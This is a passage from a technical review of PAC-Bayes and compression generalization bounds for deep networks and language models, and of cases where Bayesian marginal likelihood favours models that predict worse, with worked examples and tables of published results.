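This is the countable-hypothesis bound, which Wilson uses to argue that decades-old theory already describes how deep networks generalize. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations. For a function chosen in advance, the probability that its expected test error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). If we choose t for each function h so that this probability is at most δP(h), then the probability that any function exceeds its t is at most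 δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives the square root in the bound.

For a function h with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, ln(1/P(h)) is about 693. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is √(696/100,000), or about 8.3 percentage points. If the function gets 2% of the training examples wrong, we can be 95% confident that its expected test error is below 10.4%.

When the prior is uniform over a finite class, ln 1/P(h) is the logarithm of the number of functions, and, as Mingard and colleagues note, the formula becomes a textbook bound based on the size of the class. That version is useless for deep networks. For the small Inception network in the random-label experiment, with 32 bits per parameter and a uniform prior over all settings, the penalty is about 1,900 percentage points. A bound above 100% is called vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.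 A non-uniform prior can avoid this problem because the bound then depends on the probability of the function that training found, not on the size of the class.

The prior in the bound doesn't have to be the network's own function prior. Wilson stresses that the bound holds for any prior, even one that excludes the true function, although a poor choice makes it loose. A popular choice gives h a probability proportional to 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The size of a compressed file is an upper bound on K(h), so if a network compresses to C bits, ln 1/P(h) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With 50,000 examples, the penalty already reaches 100 percentage points when the file is about 18 kilobytes.

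### From one function to a whole posterior

The countable-hypothesis bound charges for singling out one function, even if many others would have done as well. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") charge for a distribution q over parameters instead. Lotfi and colleagues give an early version by McAllester. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every q,

average expected test error under q ≤ average training error under q + √((KL(q ‖ prior) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

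Suppose the labels contain no noise and q is the Bayesian posterior. The training error is then zero, and each function f that fits the training data S has posterior probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the marginal likelihood. The KL term is therefore exactly ln(1/P(S)). If 2⁴⁰⁰ functions fit, each with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, then P(S) is 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. For the 50,000 training examples above, the penalty is 6.6 points, compared with 8.4 if q puts all its weight on one of these functions.

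Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, extended the connection to models that predict probabilities. They measured loss by the negative log probability that a model gives to the correct label. A PAC-Bayes bound due to Catoni is then lowest for the q that minimizes

n × average training loss + KL(q ‖ prior)

The minimizing distribution is the Bayesian posterior, and the minimum is −ln P(S), the same split into fit and divergence that marginal likelihood always allows. If every loss lies between a and b, the bound becomes

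average expected loss ≤ a + (b − a)/(1 − e^(a−b)) × [1 − e^a (P(S) δ)^(1/n)]

Raising P(S) always lowers the right-hand side, so among models with the same limits a and b, the one with the highest marginal likelihood has the lowest bound. This is the best theoretical argument for the between-model claim, but it justifies only a ranking of bounds, and the models' actual losses may be in a different order.

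The guarantee can also stay loose however much data there is. If losses lie between 0 and 3, and −(1/n) ln P(S) converges to 0.2 as n grows, the bound converges to 0.57, nearly three times as high. Germain and colleagues found a similar gap in their own bound for certain unbounded losses. On synthetic regression data with 20 inputs, their bound was tighter than two alternatives for up to a million examples, but it always stayed about 0.14 above the expected loss. One of the alternatives converges to the expected loss, but it gave good guarantees only above roughly 100,000 examples, and the Bayesian posterior doesn't minimize it.

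They also repeated Bishop's polynomial example with 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The KL term grew with every added degree, while the training loss fell sharply from degree 2 to degree 3 and only slightly after that, so marginal likelihood was highest at degree 3. Every coefficient had the same prior variance, so Wilson's objection to Bishop's prior applies here too.

### How closely a bound tracked test error

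Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, proved a sharper bound for two-class problems with noise-free labels. Draw a function h from the Bayesian posterior, and call its expected test error ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data and at least 1 − γ over the draw of h,

−ln(1 − ε) < (ln 1/P(S) + ln n + ln 1/δ + ln 1/γ) / (n − 1)

The proof starts from the fact that a function with an error rate above ε fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Averaged over samples, the functions with error above ε that still fit therefore have a total prior probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If P(S) is much larger than that, they can make up only a small part of the posterior. The proof also has to account for P(S) depending on the sample, which adds the extra ln n term.

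If P(S) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, n is 50,000 and both δ and γ are 0.05, the bound on test error is 1.4%. McAllester's bound gives 8.4%, because it also covers distributions that make training errors and so needs the square root. If the prior is instead spread evenly over all functions, n two-class labels have a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and the bound is about 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

Valle-Pérez and Louis also showed why the bound should follow test error as the training set size n grows. By the chain rule, ln 1/P(S) is the sum of the model's losses on successive labels. When errors are rare and spread evenly enough over the inputs, each loss is on average close to the model's error rate when it predicts that label. If the error rate falls in proportion to n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the sum grows in proportion to n^(1−α)/(1 − α). Dividing by n gives a bound that is about 1/(1 − α) times the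 error rate, or twice the error rate when α = ½.

They tested this in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, each reduced to two classes. The architectures ranged from plain fully connected networks to ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and they trained each network until it made no errors on the training data.

| What varied | How the bound compared with measured test error |
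|---|---|
| Share of scrambled labels | Rose with test error, and ranked three datasets correctly |
| Training-set size | Fell at a similar rate, though the estimated exponents were somewhat off |
| Type of pooling, in a convolutional network | Ranked average pooling best, then max pooling, then none, as in the test results |
| Number of layers, in a convolutional network | Followed the changes closely |
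| Modern architectures, with 15,000 images | Correlated clearly, with some scatter |

The last three rows are more relevant to the between-model claim than the scrambling experiments, because the architecture changed while the data stayed the same. But the modern architectures differed little in test error, and Valle-Pérez and Louis couldn't tell whether the scatter came from the theory or from their estimates of P(S).

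Those estimates also keep the computed values from being strict guarantees. The researchers replaced each network with its infinitely wide Gaussian process, which excludes any effect of width, and then approximated that process's marginal likelihood. They also trained their networks with gradient-based optimizers, while the theorem covers draws from the exact posterior, so the theorem can't account for differences between optimizers. The amount of computation grows with the cube of n, which limits the calculation to about 100,000 examples.

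### A prior chosen before the data

All of these bounds require the prior to be chosen without looking at the data used to calculate the bound. Otherwise one could put all the prior probability on the function that training found, like MacKay's "Sure Thing", and the supposed bound on test error would be little more than the training error.

A bound can meet this condition and still reveal little about how a network learned. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) calculated bounds for heavily compressed networks. They restricted training to a random low-dimensional subspace, so that a short list of numbers determined all the weights. They then rounded those numbers to a few distinct values and encoded them efficiently. Their best compressed network for MNIST took up 0.38 kilobytes. The table shows their upper limits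 on test error, at 95% confidence, for two kinds of prior.

| Dataset | Prior independent of the data | Prior built from part of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The 16.6% bound on CIFAR-10 came from training a network on one part of the training set, centring the prior on the result, and calculating the bound from the remaining images. This is valid because the prior didn't depend on those images. But the network had done nearly all of its learning by the time the prior was fixed, and the KL term was close to zero, so the bound was in effect a test on held-out images. Hoeffding's inequality alone gives a similar guarantee. If a network is trained on other images and tested on 10,000 held-out ones, then with 95% confidence its expected error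 is at most 1.2 points above its error on those 10,000.

The 58.2% bound covers the whole of training. It is informative, since random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 90% error, but it is far above the error of a good network. It was also a large improvement on earlier work. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) had introduced compression bounds for networks of practical size and called them "far from tight".

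The bounds with data-independent priors also respond to structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, the bound was lower for a convolutional network than for a fully connected one, although each had 500,000 parameters. Shuffling the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutional filters detect, removed this advantage. Shuffling the labels instead raised both bounds to 100%. These results do not settle whether such a bound explains generalization.

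### Comparing and tuning priors

Anyone who calculates bounds for k different priors and keeps the best one has k chances to be misled. For all k bounds to hold together with probability 1 − δ, each must use δ/k, which adds ln k to the numerator of the penalty. The increase is small for a short list of priors. With 50,000 examples and a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, comparing 1,000 priors raises the penalty from 8.34 to 8.38 percentage points. Germain and colleagues also show that averaging over the k models gives a tighter bound than selecting one, because the bound then depends on the sum of their marginal likelihoods instead of the largest.

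Researchers often tune the width of a prior, or many such settings, by following the gradient of the marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues point out that this searches through uncountably many priors, so no finite ln k can account for the search and the guarantee no longer holds. This matters in practice because a tuned prior can have a very high marginal likelihood and still predict badly. Rounding each setting to a grid chosen in advance would restore the guarantee. With a 16-bit grid, each setting adds about 11 to the numerator, which is tolerable for ten settings but not for ten thousand.

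### Random draws, averages and trained networks

The bounds of McAllester and Germain limit the average error of functions drawn at random from the posterior. Bayesian practitioners usually average the predictions of many functions instead, which can do much better or somewhat worse. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to three functions, each wrong on a different third of the inputs. A random draw is wrong a third of the time, but a majority vote is never wrong. If instead functions with slightly more than half of the posterior weight are wrong on the same inputs, and the rest are always right, the vote has almost twice the error of a random draw. The vote's error can never be more than twice that of a random draw, so a bound on random draws also limits the vote's error, but only loosely.

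Ordinary training returns a single network, which is neither a random draw from the posterior nor an average over it. The theorem of Valle-Pérez and Louis covers all of the posterior except a fraction γ, so the bound could fail for a trained network only if training tended to find networks in that fraction. Experiments comparing gradient training with posterior sampling suggest that this is unlikely for small networks on easy tasks, but they don't rule it out elsewhere. Many of the tightest bounds apply to a single compressed network, or to a Gaussian distribution over weights chosen to make the bound low. These bounds don't use the Bayesian posterior, so they are not closely connected to marginal likelihood.

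### New data from the same source

These guarantees all assume that the training examples and the new examples are drawn independently from the same source. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, though one not disputed in the debate over why deep networks generalize.

Even where the assumption holds, the bound limits only the average error over the source. If 1% of inputs are of some unusual kind, a network with a guaranteed error below 1.4% could get every one of them wrong. The bound sets no limit on error for inputs that never occur in the source. Both kinds of input are off-distribution, meaning that training and test data contain them rarely or never. A higher marginal likelihood lowers the limit on average error, but the bound still applies only to the average.

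### Tighter bounds for worse networks

An upper bound on a network's error rate can be far above the actual rate. If one network has a bound of 30% and another a bound of 40%, the second may still make fewer errors. Low marginal likelihood leads to a loose bound, which is not evidence that the network predicts badly.

Researchers sometimes forget when they compare bounds that a bound only limits how high the test error can be. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and with full-batch training, which uses every example at each step and so lacks the noise that Smith and Le considered important. The bounds on test error were 74.7% and 75.3%. The researchers concluded that the noise isn't necessary for understanding why networks generalize. That may be right, but the similar bounds are weak evidence for it, because the actual test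 errors could be much lower and quite different from each other.

The bounds sometimes favour networks that generalize worse. The same researchers acknowledge that their bounds favour networks with fewer parameters, although larger networks tend to generalize better. Compressing a network by pruning it, rounding its weights or restricting it to a subspace also shrinks the penalty. Lotfi and colleagues report that these steps tighten the bound considerably but make the network generalize worse. Designing networks to minimize the bound would therefore often make them less accurate.

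Recent work on language models has reduced this conflict without removing it. Early bounds for these models covered only versions so compressed that they wrote poor text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) counted each token (a word or part of a word) as a data point instead of each document. This makes the number of data points, n, much larger, so a non-vacuous bound requires less compression. Tokens in a text are not independent, so the proof uses martingales, a tool for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

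*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor et al., 2025) derives bounds that become tighter as models grow, provided that the training data grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Larger models have less variable losses, and rounding their weights degrades their performance less. Therefore, not every bound of this type favors small models.

A bound can be non-vacuous and still guarantee little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of features it uses from a fixed dictionary, instead of by its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, the bound on the average loss is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. The bound therefore guarantees that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.7 times the probability that guessing would, while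 the measured loss corresponds to about 300 times. With a calibration sample of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and is vacuous. Gemma-2B, a larger model, does better, with bounds of 13.60 and 15.42 bits against 17.97 for guessing.

The tightest bounds so far are for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a particular task. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using tasks with answers that a program can check. For each, they trained a "teacher" model in the usual way, then trained a "student" to imitate it through a very small, coarsely rounded update to the original weights. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points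 below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

The penalty in these bounds covers only the fine-tuning update, because the prior includes the original model and everything it learned in its first round of training. The prior must also be independent of the fine-tuning examples, which is hard to verify when they come from public collections that the original model may have been trained on. Zhu and colleagues add that the bounds fail if the task changes, unless labelled examples of the new task are available, in which case one can test the model on them directly.

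In their results, compression reduced accuracy, with the students keeping between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Applying the standard fine-tuning method directly gave vacuous bounds, so only the students had a useful guarantee.

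## How marginal likelihood can prefer the model that predicts worse

A higher marginal likelihood can give a tighter bound on a model's error, but the model with the tighter bound may still predict worse. In their 2022 paper on Bayesian model selection, Lotfi and colleagues explain that marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior, while generalization depends on how well the posterior, once fitted to those data, predicts new observations. A prior can give the training data a low probability and still lead to a posterior that predicts well.

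They don't object to using marginal likelihood to test fixed hypotheses. In the early twentieth century, physicists considered several explanations for irregularities in Mercury's orbit, including an undiscovered planet, orbital debris and a change to Newton's law of gravity. Jefferys and Berger calculated in 1991 that general relativity has a much higher marginal likelihood than these rivals, because it fits the observed orbit and could not have explained many other orbits. For that comparison, what matters is the probability of the data under each theory. But someone choosing between neural networks will train them first, and wants to know how the trained networks will perform.

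The criticism applies to the between-model claim but not to the within-model claim, which compares functions under a single prior and so doesn't depend on how marginal likelihood ranks different priors. Most of the evidence comes from models simple enough for researchers to calculate the marginal likelihood exactly, so poor approximations can't explain those results.

### Three priors for one unknown mean

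The simplest of these models estimates the mean of a Gaussian distribution. Suppose that observations vary around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, and that our prior for the mean is a Gaussian with centre μ and standard deviation σ. If n observations have an average of x̄, the log marginal likelihood is

log p(D) = −½ ln(1 + nσ²) − n(x̄ − μ)² / (2(1 + nσ²)) + constant

The constant is the same for every prior. The first term penalizes a wide prior, and the second penalizes a prior centred far from the data. The posterior mean is

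(n x̄ + μ/σ²) / (n + 1/σ²)

The table compares three priors using 20 observations whose average happens to equal the true mean, 1. Scores are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a lead of 1 nat corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. The last column shows how much worse each model predicts a new observation, on average, than someone who knows the true mean.

| Prior for the mean | Log marginal likelihood, relative to the widest prior | Posterior mean | Extra loss per new observation |
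|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 10 | +4.6 | 0.9995 | 0.0006 |
| Centre 0, standard deviation 1,000 | 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0006 |
| Centre 2, standard deviation 0.3 | +4.3 | 1.36 | 0.062 |

Widening the prior from 10 to 1,000 lowers the log marginal likelihood by 4.6 nats, or odds of about 100 to 1, but barely changes the predictions. The prior centred on 2 is narrow and misplaced, with the true mean more than three standard deviations from its centre. After 20 observations, the estimate from this prior is still far off, and its extra loss is about 100 times that of the other two. Yet its log marginal likelihood is 4.3 nats higher than that of the widest prior, or odds of 75 to 1.

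As the prior widens, the marginal likelihood keeps falling toward zero, although the posterior soon stops changing. The extreme case is an improper prior, which is spread evenly over the whole number line and has no finite total. It gives a usable posterior here, but *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence* (2026) points out that its marginal likelihood contains an arbitrary constant, so we can't compare it with another model's.

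### A curve with too few waves

A similar mismatch can make marginal likelihood favour a model that is too simple. Lotfi and colleagues generated a random curve by adding up waves:

f(x) = Σ [a_d sin(dx) + b_d cos(dx)], for d = 1 to 9

The coefficients a_d and b_d came from Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1/d², so faster waves were usually smaller. The data were 100 points on the curve, with x between 0 and 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One model had waves up to order 9 and could represent the true curve, while the other had waves only up to order 3. Both had a standard normal prior on every coefficient.

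The order-9 model followed the true curve much more closely than the order-3 model, which was too simple. But the log marginal likelihood was higher for order 3 (53.8) than for order 9 (28.9). (These numbers can be positive because they are logarithms of probability densities, which can exceed 1.) The difference of 24.9 nats corresponds to odds of about 65 billion to 1 in favour of the worse predictor.

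On average over 200 orderings of the data, the order-3 model predicted the next point better at first, but the order-9 model did better beyond about 50 points. The marginal likelihood was higher for order 3 until n = 297. Anyone choosing by marginal likelihood would therefore have picked the model that predicted worse for data sets of between about 50 and 296 points.

### The weight of early predictions

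The delay arises because early predictions count as much towards the marginal likelihood as later ones. In the Gaussian example, the widest prior does badly almost entirely because of its first prediction. Averaged over random data sets with a true mean of 1, that prediction scores about 5.9 nats worse than the first prediction from the prior centred on 2. The widest prior predicts every later observation better on average, but by less than 0.2 nats each, so twenty observations are too few to make up the difference.

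In the wave example, the order-9 model falls behind over many predictions because it has 18 coefficients to learn instead of 6. After 100 points it is still 24.9 nats behind. To catch up by point 297, it needs to gain only about an eighth of a nat per point on average.

The statisticians van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij had already described this pattern in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008). They named it the catch-up phenomenon and illustrated it with the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, comparing a model that predicted each character from the one before it with a model that used the two before it. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. After that the larger model predicted better, but its marginal likelihood did not overtake the simpler model's until about character 310,000. For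 those 210,000 characters, the simpler model had the higher marginal likelihood even though it was predicting worse, by an average of about 0.19 bits per character.

Van Erven and colleagues proposed a remedy called the switch distribution. It puts a prior on sequences of models, such as "use the simple model for the first 100,000 characters, then the larger one", whereas ordinary Bayesian averaging puts a prior on which model is right. On the novel, the switch distribution began to follow the larger model almost as soon as that model started predicting better. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) uses the same method to combine models during training, because larger models often need more data before they perform well.

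### Training speed

The log marginal likelihood is the sum of a model's log predictive probabilities for successive observations, so it may seem to measure how fast the model learns. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) defines training speed as the number of data points a model needs to form an accurate posterior, and concludes that models which train faster will have a higher marginal likelihood. If we plot a model's loss on each new observation against the number it has already seen, the area under the curve is the negative log marginal likelihood. A curve that drops early tends to have a small area, which means a high marginal likelihood.

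For linear models, they turned this idea into a way of estimating marginal likelihood from ordinary training:

1. Draw the initial parameters from the prior.
2. Train on the first i − 1 observations until the parameters stop changing.
3. Record the loss on observation i.
4. Repeat for every i, and add up the losses.

In a linear model, gradient descent from a random start can produce an exact draw from the posterior at each step. The expected sum of the losses gives a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and the gap is the total KL divergence between each posterior and the next. Averaging the predictions of several trained models before scoring them tightens the bound. Lyle and colleagues proved a similar result for infinitely wide networks. They only conjectured a connection for ordinary deep networks, but they found that a similar sum of training losses predicted final test accuracy.

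The area under a learning curve depends on where the curve starts as well as how quickly it falls. Lotfi and colleagues constructed two Gaussian models in which the faster learner had the lower marginal likelihood. They argue that the claim about training speed depends on the unstated assumption that every model predicts the first observation equally well. The priors in the table give another counterexample. The widest prior has a lower marginal likelihood than the prior centred on 2, but after five observations its estimate of the mean is typically off by about 0.45, compared with 0.70 for the prior centred on 2.

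Lyle and colleagues' estimation method still gives a valid lower bound despite the counterexamples. But the counterexamples show that fast learning and high marginal likelihood don't always occur together, so evidence that fast-training networks generalize well isn't automatically evidence for the between-model claim.

### Overfitting the prior

The priors in the examples so far were fixed in advance. Empirical Bayes instead tunes a prior's settings to maximize marginal likelihood. This works well for Gaussian processes with a few settings, where Lotfi and colleagues say it often outperforms cross-validation, but tuning many settings can make the prior overfit.

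For a Gaussian process with N training outputs y, the log marginal likelihood is

log p(y) = −½ ln|K + s²I| − ½ (y − m)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m) + constant

Here m is the prior's average prediction at each training input, the matrix K describes how strongly the prior links each pair of outputs, and s² is the noise variance. Researchers usually call the first term the complexity penalty and the second the data fit.

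Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network to produce m. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units, and they tuned its approximately 2,700 parameters to maximize the marginal likelihood of 50 points from a smooth random curve. The complexity penalty doesn't apply directly to the network because m appears only in the data-fit term. The tuned model fitted the training points but made confident, incorrect predictions beyond them. With a constant m, the model's predictions there were also inaccurate, but its uncertainty was reasonable.

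Like MacKay's "Sure Thing", the tuned prior puts almost all its probability in one place, near an overfitted curve. Iwata and Ghahramani proposed a similar model in 2017 and suggested that its Bayesian inference would help reduce overfitting. MacKay advised researchers to look for new model structures when marginal likelihood and generalization correlate poorly. Lotfi and colleagues warn that this advice can also lead to overfitting, since a wider search makes it easier to find a prior that fits only the training data.

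Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) found in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that overfitting can also occur through the complexity penalty. In deep kernel learning, a neural network transforms the inputs before a Gaussian process compares them, so the network's weights affect K instead of m. They tested this on 200 noisy points from a smooth curve with one input, using a network with more than 5,000 parameters. Tuning the weights by marginal likelihood produced a jagged curve that was very inaccurate outside the training data. An ordinary neural network with the same layers, trained to minimize squared error, overfitted much less.

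They explain this result by showing that tuning makes the data-fit term the same for almost any type of K. Suppose we multiply K and s² by a common factor c. If Q is the value of (y − m)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m) before this change, the log marginal likelihood becomes

−(N/2) ln c − Q/(2c) + terms that don't depend on c

The log marginal likelihood is highest at c = Q/N, where the data-fit term is −N/2. With 200 data points that is −100, and the data-fit terms in the training runs settled near this value. Any difference in marginal likelihood between tuned models must therefore come from the complexity penalty.

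The model can reduce this penalty by making all the outputs highly correlated in K. With only a few settings to tune, it can't do this without fitting the training points worse, but thousands of network weights give it enough freedom to correlate nearly all the outputs and still fit those points. In the test, the tuned prior gave a correlation close to 1 even for distant inputs, where the true correlation was low.

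Ober and colleagues agree that a higher marginal likelihood generally improves predictions when it is used to choose a few settings. Training on small random batches reduced the overfitting. Putting a prior on the network's weights and averaging over them, instead of choosing the single best values, also corrected it. These results support a more fully Bayesian method, but they count against the common belief that the complexity penalty makes tuning safe.

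### Underfitting

Marginal likelihood can also favour a prior that excludes the best solution, if including that solution would require including many bad ones. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, with a uniform prior from 0 to some limit. Values of w between 0 and 1 fit the data moderately well. Values in a narrow band of width 0.01, just above 100, make the data 1,000 times more probable. All other values fit so badly that we can ignore them.

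If we set the likelihood in the narrow band to 1, a prior from 0 to 1 has a marginal likelihood of 0.001. A prior from 0 to 101 has a marginal likelihood of (0.001 + 0.01)/101, or about 0.00011. The narrower prior's marginal likelihood is about 9 times as high, even though that prior excludes the best values. Under the wider prior, those values would have 91% of the posterior probability.

The problem fades with more data. If a second batch of the same size squares these likelihoods and leaves the width of the band unchanged, the marginal likelihoods become 0.000001 and about 0.0001, with the wider prior's about 99 times as large as the other.

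Lotfi and colleagues found that marginal likelihood is biased towards overly smooth functions in Gaussian processes. They generated 100 data sets from a process whose length scale, which determines how quickly its functions vary, was 4. The length scale chosen by marginal likelihood was too long on average, especially with fewer than 20 observations. A longer length scale fits the training data less closely, so this is underfitting. They attribute it to tuning the length scale without allowing for uncertainty about its value.

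In another test, marginal likelihood failed only when part of the model was wrong. The researchers used 50 points from a Gaussian process with a setting α. Lower values of α make the prior's outputs more strongly correlated. When the model assumed twice the true noise, marginal likelihood was highest near α = 0, where predictions on test data were worst. When the model assumed the correct noise level, marginal likelihood was an adequate guide to α.

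### Functions that make different mistakes

Marginal likelihood depends only on how well individual functions fit the training data and on how far the posterior diverges from the prior. Averaged predictions are better than a single function's because the functions in the posterior make different mistakes, but this diversity doesn't raise the marginal likelihood.

Suppose three functions fit all the training data, and each is wrong on a different tenth of new inputs. Model A gives one of these functions a prior probability of 1/2. Model B gives each of the three a prior probability of 1/6. Both models give the rest of their prior to functions that don't fit the data, so both have a marginal likelihood of 1/2. Model A is wrong on 10% of new inputs, while a majority vote of the three functions in model B is never wrong.

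In Wilson and Izmailov's experiments with neural networks, averaging the predictions of several different solutions removed the double-descent peak. A prior that allowed only one group of similar solutions could have the same marginal likelihood as one that allowed several groups, yet give worse averaged predictions.

### Are the priors to blame?

Defenders of marginal likelihood can reply that these examples use bad priors. Hardly anyone who expects a mean near 1 would choose a standard deviation of 1,000, or centre a narrow prior on 2. A prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 has a log marginal likelihood about 2.1 nats higher than the one centred on 2, which gives odds of about 8 to 1. Its posterior mean is 0.95, so once it is included in the comparison, the model with the highest marginal likelihood predicts well.

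The wave example supports this reply even more strongly. The order-9 model's prior gave the coefficients of its fastest wave a typical size of about 1, whereas the process that generated the data made them about 1/81. Lotfi and colleagues repeated the test with an order-9 model whose prior standard deviations were 1/d², like those of the true process. With 100 data points, its marginal likelihood was about as high as the order-3 model's, and its predictions were almost identical to those of the original order-9 model. The new model also predicted well from small samples, which contradicts the usual advice to use small models for small data sets.

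Some Bayesians gave van Erven and colleagues much the same answer, calling the catch-up phenomenon "garbage in, garbage out". They would look for better models and priors rather than change how Bayesians combine them. Van Erven and colleagues replied that correct priors may be impossible to obtain, and that people in a hurry often have to use imperfect models. They also showed that if data come from a distribution p, the probability that any particular other distribution predicts them better by k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. A Bayesian who fully believed the priors in the *Dorian Gray* example would therefore have to give a result like the observed one a probability of at most about 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. But they added that large models often do start badly and end up predicting better.

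Good priors are especially hard to specify for neural networks. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that beliefs are harder to express as a prior when a model's parameters have no direct interpretation. Lotfi and colleagues agree that good priors would make the problems less severe, but point out that people compare models because they don't know which prior is reasonable. They don't regard sensitivity to the prior as a flaw, since marginal likelihood is supposed to measure how well the prior predicted the data. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) similarly notes that marginal likelihood penalizes complexity as the prior defines it, and that definition may not suit the task.

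Bad priors explain the failures, but it still isn't true in general that the model with the higher marginal likelihood predicts better. Marginal likelihood can be used to find a good prior in a list that contains one. If every prior on the list is flawed, the one with the highest marginal likelihood may not give the best predictions.

### Does more data solve the problem?

Another defence of marginal likelihood is that it chooses the true model once there is enough data, provided that model is among the candidates. Van Erven and colleagues confirm that this usually holds under weak conditions, and in the wave example it happens at n = 297. They regard this as a real advantage over leave-one-out cross-validation, which often predicts better but may never settle on the true model. The advantage matters, for instance, to a scientist who wants to know whether one variable affects another.

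The defence doesn't apply in the same way when several candidates include the truth. In the Gaussian example, every prior gives some probability to means near 1. If the average of the observations stays at 1 as their number grows, the odds favouring the prior centred on 2 over the widest prior fall from 75 to 1 towards about 13 to 1, but the preference never reverses. More data removes the harm instead, because the two posteriors converge. After 2,000 observations, the prior centred on 2 gives an estimate of about 1.006.

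In a conference poster, *Bayesian Model Selection*, Kirsch (2023) separates two reasons why models may predict differently. Prior-data conflict means that the prior gives low probability to the kind of data that occurred, and its effect shrinks as data accumulate. Misspecification means that no setting of the model's parameters matches the true process, and more data can't fix that. The model with the more suitable prior may also be the more misspecified one. With limited data, marginal likelihood and measures of training speed can then favour that model even though the other generalizes better. In the limit of infinite data, the least misspecified model performs best, but Kirsch warns that even a large data set can be far from that limit.

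If none of the models is true but larger ones keep getting closer to the truth, the best choice changes as the data set grows. Van Erven and colleagues argue that Bayesian selection can switch models too late each time, which slows the improvement of its predictions. In many such cases, its predictions approach the truth more slowly than the best possible rate, by a factor that grows with log n, where n is the number of data points. Leave-one-out cross-validation achieves the best rate in these cases.

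Probably no standard network exactly represents the process that generates real images, so a guarantee about finding the true model is of limited help in choosing an architecture. Lotfi and colleagues compared six architectures on up to 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and judged that this was far too little data for such a guarantee to take effect.

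## Marginal likelihood estimates tested on trained networks

Researchers can calculate marginal likelihood exactly for simple models such as Gaussian processes and sums of waves. For a trained image classifier they have to estimate it, and a poor estimate can rank networks wrongly even when the exact values would rank them correctly. An experiment on real networks therefore tests both the estimate and the claim that networks with higher marginal likelihood generalize better.

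### Why large networks need an estimate

The marginal likelihood is defined as an average over the prior, so a simple way to estimate it is to draw many parameter settings from the prior and average the probability that each gives to the training labels. This fails for large networks because almost all of the average comes from settings that are almost never drawn. If a random network has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of producing all the training labels, we would need about 10³⁰¹ draws to expect one success.

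Importance sampling instead takes the draws from a distribution q that favours good settings, and then corrects for having done so:

p(D|M) ≈ average of p(D|w,M) p(w|M) / q(w), for w drawn from q

If q were the exact posterior, any single draw would give the exact marginal likelihood. But calculating the posterior density requires dividing by the marginal likelihood, which is unknown. Lotfi and colleagues note that with an approximate posterior, the estimate still varies too much from one set of draws to the next.

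Valle-Pérez and Louis avoided the problem by replacing each network with the Gaussian process it approaches at infinite width. The other common estimates keep the finite network and are computed from the region of parameter space around the trained solution.

### The Laplace approximation

If training ends at the setting w\*, ideally the most probable one under the posterior, MacKay's approximation by a single Gaussian peak gives

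log p(D|M) ≈ log p(D|w\*,M) + log p(w\*|M) + (k/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det H

Here k is the number of parameters, and H is the k-by-k matrix of second derivatives of −log [p(D|w,M) p(w|M)] at w\*. Its determinant is large when the posterior falls away steeply. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with precision τ (the inverse of its variance, so a low precision means a wide prior), the right-hand side becomes

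log p(D|w\*,M) − (τ/2)|w\*|² − ½ Σ ln(1 + hᵢ/τ)

The number hᵢ is the curvature of the training loss in the i-th direction. When hᵢ is far above τ, the data determine that direction well, and it lowers the log marginal likelihood by about ½ ln(hᵢ/τ).

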